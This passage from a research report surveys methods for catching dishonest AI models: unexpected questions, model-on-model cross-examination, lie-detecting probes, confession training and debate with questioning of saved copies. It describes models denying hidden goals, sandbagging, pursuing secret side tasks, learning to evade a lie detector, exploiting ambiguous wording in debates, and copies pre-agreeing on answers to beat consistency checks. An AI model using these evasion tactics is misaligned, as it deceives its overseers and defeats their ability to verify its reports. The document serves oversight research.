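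Adding provers doesn't solve the problem. Fortnow and colleagues construct a box that holds a yes or a no for every string of n bits, and consider the claim that every entry is a yes. For strings of 40 bits, the box has about a trillion entries. If a single entry is a no, a fast verifier will almost certainly miss it, and provers who answer as if it were a yes can't contradict themselves, because no other entry depends on it. An overseer looking for one missing test in an enormous suite has the same problem.

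Spot checks still work with human judgments, at the rates in the earlier table, but the verifier can no longer catch a single error with a handful of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restore that ability, under additional assumptions, by making two provers compete.

Chen, Kalai and Xi look for protocols that need only one prover. No such protocol can work for every computation, because the result may depend on every judgment being right, and the verifier would then have to check them all. They therefore consider computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the judgments are wrong. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the verifier needs a number of human judgments roughly proportional to 1/ε, however many the full computation uses. Their protocols for judgments that depend on earlier ones also make the prover commit to its record of questions and answers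 at the start, so that it can't rewrite the record once it learns which entries the verifier will inspect. If the black box the verifier queries is a low-degree polynomial, as a suitably encoded database can be, the verifier needs only one query.

They consider the first condition natural for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a single mistake could overturn wouldn't mean much. Where a conclusion is too fragile, they suggest rephrasing the question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Similarly, if the developer would make the same decision with up to 19 tests missing from the test suite, the overseer only has to detect gaps of 20 or more, which takes 27 requests instead of 190.

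## What unexpected and follow-up questions have caught

The spot checks described above rely on a record that the overseer can trust. Police officers and airport staff often have only a person's story and a few minutes to ask about it. Psychologists have therefore studied whether unexpected questions can expose a false story without such a record, and computer scientists have since tried similar questioning on language models.

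### Two people describe one lunch

According to CREST, a British research center on security threats, liars who expect an interview usually prepare answers to the questions they anticipate, and planned lies contain fewer signs of deceit than spontaneous ones. The plan fails if they guess the questions wrongly. In this report's terms, a liar's success depends on coverage, which an interviewer can reduce by asking about something the liar didn't consider.

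Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, tested unexpected questions on pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs were lying. The interviewer saw each person separately and began with predictable questions, such as what they had done in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked about space and time, such as where the two had sat in relation to the front door and how long the food had taken to arrive, and had each person draw the restaurant's layout.

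The lying pairs matched each other less well than the honest pairs, but only on the unexpected questions. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers by how well the pairs matched, and the drawings worked best.

Unexpected questions help when the liars' shared story leaves the answer open. These liars had agreed to say they had lunch together, but their story didn't include where the table was. Each of them had to invent a position, and people who invent details separately often disagree. If a lying pair had eaten in the same restaurant a week earlier and agreed to describe that meal, the same questions would probably not have exposed them.

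### Stories told at the airport

Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, trained security agents at major European airports to question passengers in stages. The agent first chats to learn how the passenger normally talks, then asks open, unpredictable questions that commit the passenger to an account, and then tests that account with specific questions. Bower, in *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*, gives the example of asking a passenger who claims to have studied at Oxford how to get from the train station to the university by public transport. The passenger can't switch to a more familiar university because they have already committed to Oxford.

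The researchers randomly chose 79 of 162 agents for two weeks of training, while the rest kept looking for signs of nervousness. They then sent 204 volunteers through the airports with false stories about their backgrounds. Each volunteer had a week to research and rehearse the story, and earned £60, or £120 if no agent saw through it.

Agents using the new method caught 66% of the volunteers they questioned, and agents using the standard method caught fewer than 5%. The University of Sussex's *Airport security study shows fraudsters more likely to be caught through conversation* reports that the new method's detection rate rose from 60% in the first month to 72% in the sixth, while the standard method's fell from 6% to zero.

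This result can't be attributed to surprise alone, because the trained agents checked what passengers knew, while the others watched for fidgeting and a lack of eye contact, which are poor signs of lying. A fairer test of surprise would have compared unpredictable questions about knowledge with predictable ones. The volunteers also knew they were in no danger of arrest, as the psychologist Mark Frank pointed out to Bower, so they may have behaved differently from real smugglers. Ormerod and Dando market the method through a company, which gives them a stake in the result.

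The agents flagged only a fraction of 1% of genuine passengers, but there were about 1,000 genuine passengers for every volunteer. If that rate were 0.5%, agents screening 100,000 genuine passengers and 100 volunteers would flag 500 genuine passengers and 66 volunteers, so only about 12% of the people they flagged would be known liars. An overseer whose models are nearly all honest would face the same problem.

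### Surprise is hard on honest people too

Ormerod later helped run an experiment that did compare different kinds of question. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, recruited 120 students. Half carried out a task that involved fetching boxes from another building on campus. The other half received the same instructions and map, and had five minutes to prepare a story about having done it. Ten doctoral students then interviewed them with ten fixed questions. The first five were always general. The last five were also general, about how the student had planned the task, or about space and time. In a second experiment, 111 other people read transcripts of the last five answers.

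| Topic of the last five questions | Interviewers: truth-tellers judged correctly | Interviewers: liars judged correctly | Readers: truth-tellers judged correctly | Readers: liars judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 75% | 20% | 60% | 43% |
| Planning | 60% | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| Space and time | 75% | 55% | 67% | 70% |

Overall, the interviewers were right 54% of the time, which is no better than chance. They did best with questions about space and time, at 65%, but there were only 40 such interviews, so this could also have been luck. Readers of the transcripts reached 68% on the same kind of question, clearly better than chance. The answers evidently contained some useful information that the interviewers failed to use. Interviewers who based their judgments on what people said tended to do slightly better, though this explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

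The experiment also found that unexpected questions made interviews harder by about the same amount for liars and truth-tellers, although liars rated the interviews more difficult overall (4.5 out of 7, compared with 2.3). This undermines the usual explanation of why surprise works, which is that an unexpected question makes a liar think harder but lets an honest person simply remember. An interviewer who treats hesitation after a surprising question as a sign of lying will therefore suspect honest people too.

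Planning questions did poorly even though the students found them as unexpected as the questions about space and time. One of them was what the student would have done if the main door had been locked. Anyone who had read the instructions could answer that, including the liars. To catch a liar, an unexpected question also has to be about something that a person would know only from having done the task.

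*Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer, 2019) found no benefit from asking unexpected questions. Some students planned to install a presentation program on a university computer, and others planned to install a virus, with the presentation as their cover story. A supposed IT employee intercepted and questioned them before they could do either. As intended, the students rated questions about planning as less expected and harder than questions about their intentions. Yet liars' answers were no less detailed or plausible than truth-tellers' answers and, if anything, were slightly more detailed.

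Bogaard and colleagues suggest that future events may be a bad subject for this method, because an honest person has no memory of them. Some students were also unfamiliar with the topic of the presentation, which may have mattered more than whether they were lying. With 75 usable interviews, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

In two further experiments on intentions, with 85 and 84 participants, researchers tried asking the unexpected questions first to disrupt the liars' plans. *Unexpected questions in deception detection interviews* reports that the order made little difference and that liars did not stand out more on unexpected questions than on expected ones. An earlier study of travel plans had found that liars gave more detailed answers than honest people to expected questions and less detailed answers to unexpected ones. Its researchers suspected that the liars had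 prepared more detail than most honest people would offer.

### The dispute over the averages

Pooled studies have not settled the matter. A review of 206 experiments found that people distinguish lies from truth only 54% of the time. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) combined studies of the "cognitive approach", which uses unexpected questions along with other ways of making lying harder. They put its accuracy at 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

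Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) reanalyzed the same data in *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* and called the advantage "much smaller than previously claimed". They objected mainly that the average mixed people's judgments with statistical classifications based on features of the transcripts. Parkhouse and Ormerod give the separate figures as 62% for people and 78% for statistics. A statistical rule can look better than it is if researchers develop and test it on the same interviews. ZME Science's *How to spot a liar* describes a later review of 23 studies with nearly 3,000 participants, in which naive observers using the cognitive approach were right only 52% of the time.

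Unexpected questions sometimes draw out real differences between answers, but a person in conversation often misses them. An overseer of language models can avoid part of this problem by using software to store every answer and compare it with every other, though this helps only if the answers differ.

### One model examines another

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea of cross-examining a witness. One language model, the examinee, makes a factual claim. Another, the examiner, asks questions about the claim, follows up for up to five rounds and then decides whether the claim is correct. In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the original claim.

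An examination took six or seven questions on average. When ChatGPT examined each of its own claims three times and the majority verdict counted, it caught 76% to 84% of the wrong ones across four sets of questions. Asking only "Are you sure?" caught 18% to 36%. The published figures also imply that the examiner rejected roughly 3% to 15% of the correct claims, depending on the set. Between 9% and 15% of examinations ended without a clear verdict, and the researchers counted these as rejections.

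Cohen and colleagues report that the share of wrong claims GPT-3 caught fell by 6% to 10% when they removed the follow-up questions. But they measured that drop from the version with three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups performed about as well as the version without them on three of the four sets. Some of the apparent benefit of follow-ups may therefore come from repeating the examination.

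The method did worst when the examinee's errors supported each other. The researchers read 96 examinations by hand and found that the examinee had given at least one further wrong answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. They suggest that the model had absorbed a large set of consistent false beliefs. In one case, the examinee said that an octahedron has eight corners, with three edges meeting at each. An octahedron has six corners with four edges at each, but both answers are true of a cube. A further question might get another answer that fits a cube, even though nobody prepared these answers to deceive.

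These mistakes came from 2022 and 2023 models that had no reason to defend them. Zhang and colleagues' simulations, described earlier, used a similar format with stronger models and much harder questions. One examiner in those simulations accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Six or seven questions can expose a model that is unsure of a fact, but they help much less when the examiner can't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

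### Finding better follow-up questions

Some follow-up questions could never reveal a contradiction, whatever the answer. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to write better ones by breaking a model's explanation into short factual statements and looking for links between them. Their system turns the links into yes-or-no questions and records the answer a consistent model should give to each.

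In one example, a guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while another hands out flyers, and a model has to say who is giving. It picks the guest with the flyers, although its explanation describes the other guest as giving items. The system then asks, "Is donating items giving?" To be consistent with its choice, the model would have to answer no.

Three people rated each question. At least two gave top marks to 45.0% of the questions from the best version of the system, compared with 38.3% when a language model wrote the questions by itself. More importantly, the system produced no usable question 30% of the time, a failure that software can detect. The language model failed this way only 6.7% of the time, but more than half of its output was weak questions that looked usable.

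The evidence is thin, because all the questions concerned 20 explanations from one older model, and 18 of 40 questions got top marks, against 23 of 60. Villa and colleagues also picked the best of many versions on those same explanations, which tends to make the winner look better than it is. They rated the questions but did not measure how many false explanations the questions exposed.

Two of their findings could still help an overseer. When the number of questions requested at once for each explanation rose from one to three, the share with top marks fell from 37.5% to 21.7%. Longer explanations led to better questions, though no explanation had more than four sentences. An agent that reports only "all 200 tests passed" gives an overseer little to ask about, so it makes sense to require a fuller report before the questions begin.

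### Contradictions without an answer key

Fluri and colleagues applied consistency checks to tasks where a model might outperform every human judge. A strong chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and a language model granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record. The researchers could detect both inconsistencies without knowing the best chess move or the right bail decision.

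Two of the same researchers later worked on *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which measures a contradiction by how much a trader could earn from it. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. For each candidate, a trader could charge 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, and the guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents measures the inconsistency.

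The researchers found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known. This makes consistency useful for comparing forecasters who are trying to be right. It would be less useful against a model trying to pass the check, because a model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always gives an event and its opposite a total of 100%, even if it knows nothing about either.

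### Questions unrelated to the lie

A check that looks only for contradictions cannot catch a coherent false account, so some researchers look for other traces of lying. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked models a fixed set of yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. They passed the replies to a simple statistical classifier that had learned how replies after a lie differ from replies after a true answer. They trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5 with instructions to lie about facts, but it also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies that a model told while acting as a salesperson.

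A model that has prepared a perfect account of its work has no reason to prepare answers to unrelated questions. But a fixed list of questions is easy to prepare for once it is known. If a model could answer the listed questions as it would after telling the truth, the classifier could not use those answers to detect a lie.

*Telling FIBS* also uses follow-up questions, but adds probes that read the model's internal activity to estimate whether it believes its latest statement is false. The researchers trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations. In about three quarters of these, they had added a follow-up question to an existing exchange. These conversations include all four combinations of honest and deceptive answers to the first question and the follow-up. A probe therefore can't succeed just by recognizing that the conversation contains a lie, since a model that lied at first may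 be telling the truth when it admits to it.

At test time, the researchers often supply the model's reply themselves. They insert "Yes" after a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", then insert "No" instead, and compare the probe's scores. Preparing an answer doesn't directly protect the model against this, even if it knows exactly which question is coming.

### The same denial, true and false

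One test in *Telling FIBS* compares two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. The researchers trained one to pursue that goal, so its denial is a lie, while the other is telling the truth. They removed the models' written reasoning, which left conversations with the same structure. Neither a reader nor a consistency check on the visible answers could identify the false denial.

A probe distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUC of 99.5%, meaning that it scores a random false denial higher than a random honest one 99.5% of the time. With a fixed threshold, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones.

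The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models that the researchers trained or borrowed for these tests. It was 81% and 83% for two others, and only 63% for a model trained to underperform secretly in mathematics. The researchers found evidence that this model may not have believed it had the goal it was denying. When they placed an example of the hidden behavior in its context, the AUC rose to 93%.

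Another model had learned to steer paying business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with other users. The probe caught nearly all the model's lies to business customers, but it flagged only 2% of the model's denials when other users asked about the same goal. The researchers suggest that, in the role it plays for those other users, the model may in some sense believe it has no such goal. An overseer who questions a model in a setting where the goal is inactive could therefore miss it.

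The same limitation would apply to motivated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Mythos 5 often convinced itself that the person it was attacking was simulated. If it had told a questioner that the person was simulated, a probe that detects statements the model believes to be false might not have flagged the answer.

Overseers may not always need access to the model's internal activity. The researchers also compared the probabilities that the model gave to an admission and to a denial after the follow-up question. This simpler score reached a median AUC of 91.3% across the eight models, compared with 90.8% for the main probe. So a model can deny a lie while still giving the admission a higher probability than it would after telling the truth, which an overseer can't see from the chosen reply alone.

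The researchers also put follow-up questions to agents after every action. Some agents had instructions to complete a hidden task alongside the one the user had requested. The researchers tried three questions:

- whether the agent had acted against the user's intent
- whether it had done anything the user had not asked for
- whether it had taken steps toward a hidden side task

The most specific question worked best in long sessions, where vaguer questions caused too many false alarms. The choice of question made a large difference for small models but little for larger ones.

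The best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged more of the steps after the hidden task began than another language model did by reading the actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the difference was 25 to 28 percentage points. But if false alarms were independent, an honest agent would still trigger at least one in 63% of 100-step sessions.

### Training a model to confess

An overseer could instead try rewarding the model for answering truthfully. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) describes a model that first answers normally and then, on request, writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. During training, the reward for this confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model can admit to cheating without losing the reward it got by cheating.

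The model always knows what the question will be, so this method doesn't rely on surprise. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, GPT-5 Thinking both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. Training made confessions only modestly more honest.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports a larger effect from simpler training. The researchers taught models to admit factual mistakes when asked. Afterward, the models also usually admitted to hidden goals that the researchers had instructed them to pursue, even under pressure to keep quiet, whereas models without this training lied. The models could read these goals in their context, and a goal acquired in training might be harder for them to report.

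*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, honest persona to a model as a small set of extra weights, which stay off while the model works. After the model answers, the overseer switches the persona on and asks it to review the answer. The persona can use the internal state that the original model built up while reading and writing, including anything the model stored there for later questions, so a dishonest model's preparation could become evidence for the overseer.

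All such methods must recognize honesty during training, and mistakes in doing so can make deception worse. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a lie detector to help decide which answers to reward. Under some conditions, the trained models learned to evade the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught a high enough share of lies or when training kept the model close enough to its original behavior. An overseer who trains against a set of follow-up questions should therefore keep other questions and detectors out of training.

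### How far the comparison with people goes

Human liars have trouble with unexpected questions because details are hard to invent and remember. Language models don't face either problem in quite the same way. A model's earlier answers stay in its context, so it can reread them before replying. Deriving a new answer may also take little computation, as when the agent that skipped 80 tests multiplies 200 by 3 to get a total time. Many of the models that Vaugrante and colleagues tested still failed to sustain a lie through one follow-up question, but they had at least as much trouble continuing to deceive as working out a consistent answer.

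The more useful lesson from the human studies is to ask about details that the prepared answers don't cover. Pairs of liars disagreed about the layout of a restaurant because their story didn't include one. The students' planning questions failed because the instructions supplied the answers. The same lesson applies to questions for the agent.

| Question to the agent | Would it probably expect this? | Can it derive an answer from its false account? |
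|---|---|---|
| How long did the whole run take? | Yes | Yes, 600 seconds |
| How long did tests 51 to 100 take? | No | Yes, 150 seconds |
| What would you have done if a test had crashed? | No | Yes, from the instructions |
| Which tests printed a warning? | No | No, unless it invented the warnings in advance |

Only the last question requires the agent to invent something new. The invented answer exposes the lie only if the overseer can compare it with a log or with another answer to the same question. An honest agent may also fail to recall which tests printed warnings if its context no longer contains the output, just as truthful people can struggle with surprising questions.

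Models differ from people most in how an overseer can question them. An interviewer can surprise a person with a question only once, and each question gives the person a hint about the next. An overseer who has saved a model's state can restore it after each question, so the model answers every question as if it were the first. The overseer can also ask the same model both expected and unexpected questions, while Parkhouse and Ormerod had to compare different groups of students.

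Agreement between two copies of a model is weaker evidence of honesty than agreement between two people. People who invent a seating plan separately will often choose different tables, but copies share their weights and context and may invent the same warnings for the same tests. Once developers have trained a model on a published list of surprising questions, those questions may also no longer surprise any of its copies.

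## Debate and the questioning of separate copies

In earlier sections, the overseer had to work out what to ask. In a debate, a second model with similar abilities looks for the weak point in the first model's argument, and the overseer only has to judge.

### How a debate runs

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tested Irving and colleagues' proposal on people in the second half of 2019. Two people debated a tricky physics question, one arguing honestly for the right answer and the other arguing for a wrong one. In one question, the judge had to decide whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

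Free-form debates fell short of this, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The team therefore adopted stricter rules:

1. Each debater supports its position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to the other's claims, or to the way they fit together.
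3. Each debater concedes or contests the objections to its own argument.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When the debate reaches its maximum depth or no contested objections remain, the judge decides the last round, and its winner wins the whole debate.

The judge then has to settle only one narrow disagreement. An honest debater can aim its objections at a false claim, as long as the claim has a fixed meaning.

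### Leaving a word vague

Nobody can define every term in 250 characters, so a judge can't treat vagueness as proof of dishonesty. A dishonest debater can exploit this by using a word with two meanings, one that makes its claim true and another that makes the claim support its conclusion. The debater waits to see what the opponent attacks and then chooses the meaning it needs.

In the researchers' example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to its claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater defends this claim by saying that three primes are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. It lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first count, or 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. Each list looks right on its own, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

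No single meaning of "between" makes the whole argument work.

| Meaning of "between" | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the upper end only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second count is wrong |
| Includes the lower end only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The first count is wrong |
| Includes both ends | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | The counts are right, but both include 5 |
| Includes neither end | 2, 3 | 7 | Both counts are wrong |

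An opponent could explain this trick to the judge in a sentence or two. Explaining it is much harder when the concepts are unfamiliar. In the physics debates, "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable meanings, depending partly on whether the iceberg included the air inside it.

Here the liar benefits from not preparing, because if it had chosen a definition in advance, it would have had to defend that definition against either challenge.

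### Questioning a saved copy

Cross-examination removes this advantage. Instead of making an argument, a debater may question a copy of its opponent saved just after the opponent wrote the disputed text. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The debater may ask the same question about ten times, each time to a fresh copy, and choose which answer to show the judge.

In the example, the honest debater asks the copy what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy, not knowing which count the honest debater will challenge, answers that the range includes numbers greater than 5 and up to 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater challenges the second count. If the copy had included 5 in both ranges, the honest debater would have objected that the two counts don't add up to five different primes. If the copies contradict each other or the dishonest debater's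 later statements, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

The dishonest debater therefore has to prepare by settling every important detail before it knows the challenge. But the more completely it works out a false argument, the more definite the flaw's location becomes. An honest debater also has to prepare, because clear notes help keep its copies from accidentally contradicting each other. To imitate copies with people, Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two. One member leaves the room while the other debates and writes notes explaining what they mean. The absent member later has to answer questions using those notes.

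The agent that skipped 80 tests could use the same trick with its claim that it "ran" all 200. If an opponent pointed to the missing log entries, the agent could say it meant that the test program had loaded all 200 tests. If someone asked whether the code was safe to release, it could say that all 200 had produced results. A copy saved just after the report would have to choose a meaning before hearing either challenge. If it says that every test produced a result, the opponent can point to a missing entry, but the judge needs the log to confirm that the entry is missing, whereas in the example about primes the judge only had to check the arithmetic.

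Asking ten copies makes contradictions easier to find, including innocent ones. If a debater hasn't settled on a definition and its copies give the less common one 20% of the time, at least one of the ten will give it in 89% of cases. If an honest debater's copies misstate its meaning 5% of the time, the opponent will find at least one misstatement in 40% of cases. A judge who sees only the answer the opponent picks can't tell how many of the others agreed with the debater, so it would help to show the judge all ten.

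### What cross-examination adds in theory

Irving and colleagues showed that ordinary debate lets a fast judge settle any problem in PSPACE, if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, for much the same reason that separated provers can prove more than a single prover can.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps. If the judge could read the state of the computation at any point, the honest debater could ask for the state halfway through and then contest the half that contains an error. After n halvings, a single step would remain for the judge to check. But the states may be too long to read, so the judge sees only vague summaries. The dishonest debater can then interpret each summary to suit whichever half its opponent contests.

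With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of its opponent, saved before the first halving, for any single digit of any state. The copies' answers can't depend on which half is in dispute, so they work like a fixed table of every state. If the result is false, the table contains at least one wrong step, and the halvings lead to one. The dishonest debater can't hide the wrong step by changing a digit at the end, because the new digit would contradict the copies' answers.

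The argument assumes that the honest debater knows what its opponent's copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by making the two debaters copies of one model. A commenter on their post objected that each copy could spend its effort working out its own side. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal activity as well as their weights, though this remained uncertain.

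### Checking one step

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient if an honest debater can win with a practical amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computation, while the judge does far less work than either. In their version of cross-examination, the debaters and the judge can all question independent copies of either debater, and the copies can't communicate. The judge can also read only selected parts of the transcript. A developer could create the copies by running the model several times or by removing earlier messages from its context.

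The protocol has three steps:

1. The first debater writes out every step of the computation that supports its answer, including predictions of any human judgments it relies on.
2. The second debater names one step that it considers wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person if the step is a matter of human judgment.

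If the answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest second debater can find it by carrying out the computation itself. The table shows how the resources needed grow for a computation that takes T steps, uses an amount S of memory, and has people answer questions of length ℓ.

| Cost | Without cross-examination | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Computation by an honest debater | T log T | T log T |
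| Computation by the judge | S log T | ℓ log T |
| Human judgments | A fixed number | A fixed number |

With cross-examination, the judge therefore doesn't have to read whole states of the computation, which may be very large. In both versions, the number of human judgments doesn't depend on the length of the computation.

With the random spot checks described earlier, an overseer needed 190 requests for a 95% chance of finding one missing test among 200. A second debater who knows which test is missing can name it, so the overseer has to check only one entry. But somebody still has to examine all 200 tests, and the overseer now relies on the second debater to do it.

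Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge needs to read. Suppose the computation is a circuit of about a million (2²⁰) simple logic gates, and the first debater writes down the output of each gate. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate the second debater disputes, one for the gate's claimed output and two for its inputs. For problems in PSPACE, the judge gains nothing by making random choices, because an opponent already points to the error. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

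People don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also has a version of debate for uncertain judgments. In its example, the first debater reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the second debater disputes the estimate, the judge asks human raters, and the first debater wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw.

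The number of ratings needed grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final result depends on small changes in the probabilities. It doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but the constants in the proof are so large that even when K is 1, the formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Large constants are acceptable in a proof of this kind, but a practical version would need much smaller ones.

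### Copies that agree without communicating

The theorems require that copies can't communicate, but copies with the same weights and context may still give the same answer. This is harmless when they agree on a definition that the opponent can then attack, but it is a problem if a copy can work out which answer the debater will need later.

A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' post pointed out that a copy could win by predicting how the debate would unfold. For example, a copy that expects a challenge to the number of primes between 5 and 10 could include 5 in the range. If the challenge came, the debater would list 5 and 7 without contradicting its copy.

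This strategy fails if the opponent questions the copy before deciding what to challenge. The opponent can then attack whichever part of the argument the copy's definition makes false. The commenter similarly recommended questioning a debater as soon as an ambiguity appears.

Other commenters discussed a simpler rule, under which a debater loses if it and its copy answer a yes-or-no question differently. The two could match by always answering yes, so one commenter suggested reversing the question at random for one of them. The rule could also hurt honest debaters, because an opponent could ask something so obscure that two honest copies would disagree.

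Barnes and colleagues had a more general worry about cross-examination, which rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while matching its own copies. They think the resulting game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, and they compare it to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two.

Suppose two teams play rock-paper-scissors, and a team whose members all make the same move beats a team whose members don't. If the members of each team match, the usual rules apply. A team that always plays rock will lose to a team that always plays paper. If each member of a team chooses at random, they will sometimes fail to match, and opponents who stick to one well-chosen move will win on average. Every strategy can therefore be beaten by another, and models training against each other might keep switching strategies without settling on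 honesty.

The two members could avoid the problem in this small game by secretly agreeing on a random move beforehand. They would then always match and remain unpredictable. A model could do the same by writing a random choice in its private notes before the developer saves the copy. An overseer who wants independent copies therefore has to prevent them from communicating and also know what they prepared together.

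Ordinary coordination games provide some evidence of how easily models match each other's answers. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They ran each question 90 times with the options in different orders, and measured how often two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. The models matched more often than people when told simply to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on cultural knowledge.

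Models from the same family matched substantially more often than mixed groups because their answers were less varied. Two copies of one model have even more in common, so they would probably match more often. This suggests that copies can agree on details that none of them prepared. If they match on each such detail 90% of the time, and each match is independent of the others, ten questions will expose a disagreement in about 65% of cases, compared with about 10% if they match 99% of the time.

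More reasoning did not help the models coordinate, and sometimes made them worse at it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. An overseer could exploit this habit by giving each copy the options in a different order. However, the models in these games were not defending a lie, and no opponent was trying to expose them.

Shared habits also matter for the version of doubly-efficient debate with uncertain judgments. In that version, each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number, and the protocol combines the two numbers so that neither debater controls the outcome. This doesn't work if the copies tend to choose predictable numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' computer-checked proof of the theorem uses an outside source of randomness instead.

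### A flaw that neither side can find

Cross-examination forces a dishonest debater to commit to an argument with a flaw in a specific place. The honest debater still has to find the flaw, which can be impractical even when both sides know it exists. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a very large number is prime, and it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to find it. If it picks a range at random, it will probably pick a true claim and lose.

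Questioning separate copies doesn't help, because they can all give the same ranges and make the same claims about them. The dishonest debater can prepare such an argument with little work, since it doesn't need to know where the flaw is either.

The problem also arises in ordinary debates. While playing both sides of a physics debate, Barnes was fairly sure that an argument based on Bernoulli's principle was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

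Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the first debater write out the complete argument, so the second can check it with about as much computation as the first used to produce it. The drawback is that a model submitting a large piece of software would have to explain in full why every part works.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw in the other side's argument. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator states how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses one and says whether its estimate is too high, too low or about right. The two repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover earns more for exposing larger errors in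 the estimates, but only if it identifies their direction.

Suppose one of the prover's ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true claim, whose estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

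An honest prover faces a harder task than in ordinary debate, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on every claim. Its argument has to be stable, which the researchers define using a number ρ:

if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing

Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has a ρ of 10, because a single false claim defeats it. The report that all 200 tests ran has a ρ of 200.

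The protocol rejects a true conclusion if the only arguments for it are unstable. The researchers accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated false one. Like Chen, Kalai and Xi, they consider such a restriction natural for human judgments.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and the right strategy for the estimator depends on the prover's strategy. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of five, an honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/4,096, which would be a weak signal for training. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

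### Sampling a stable argument

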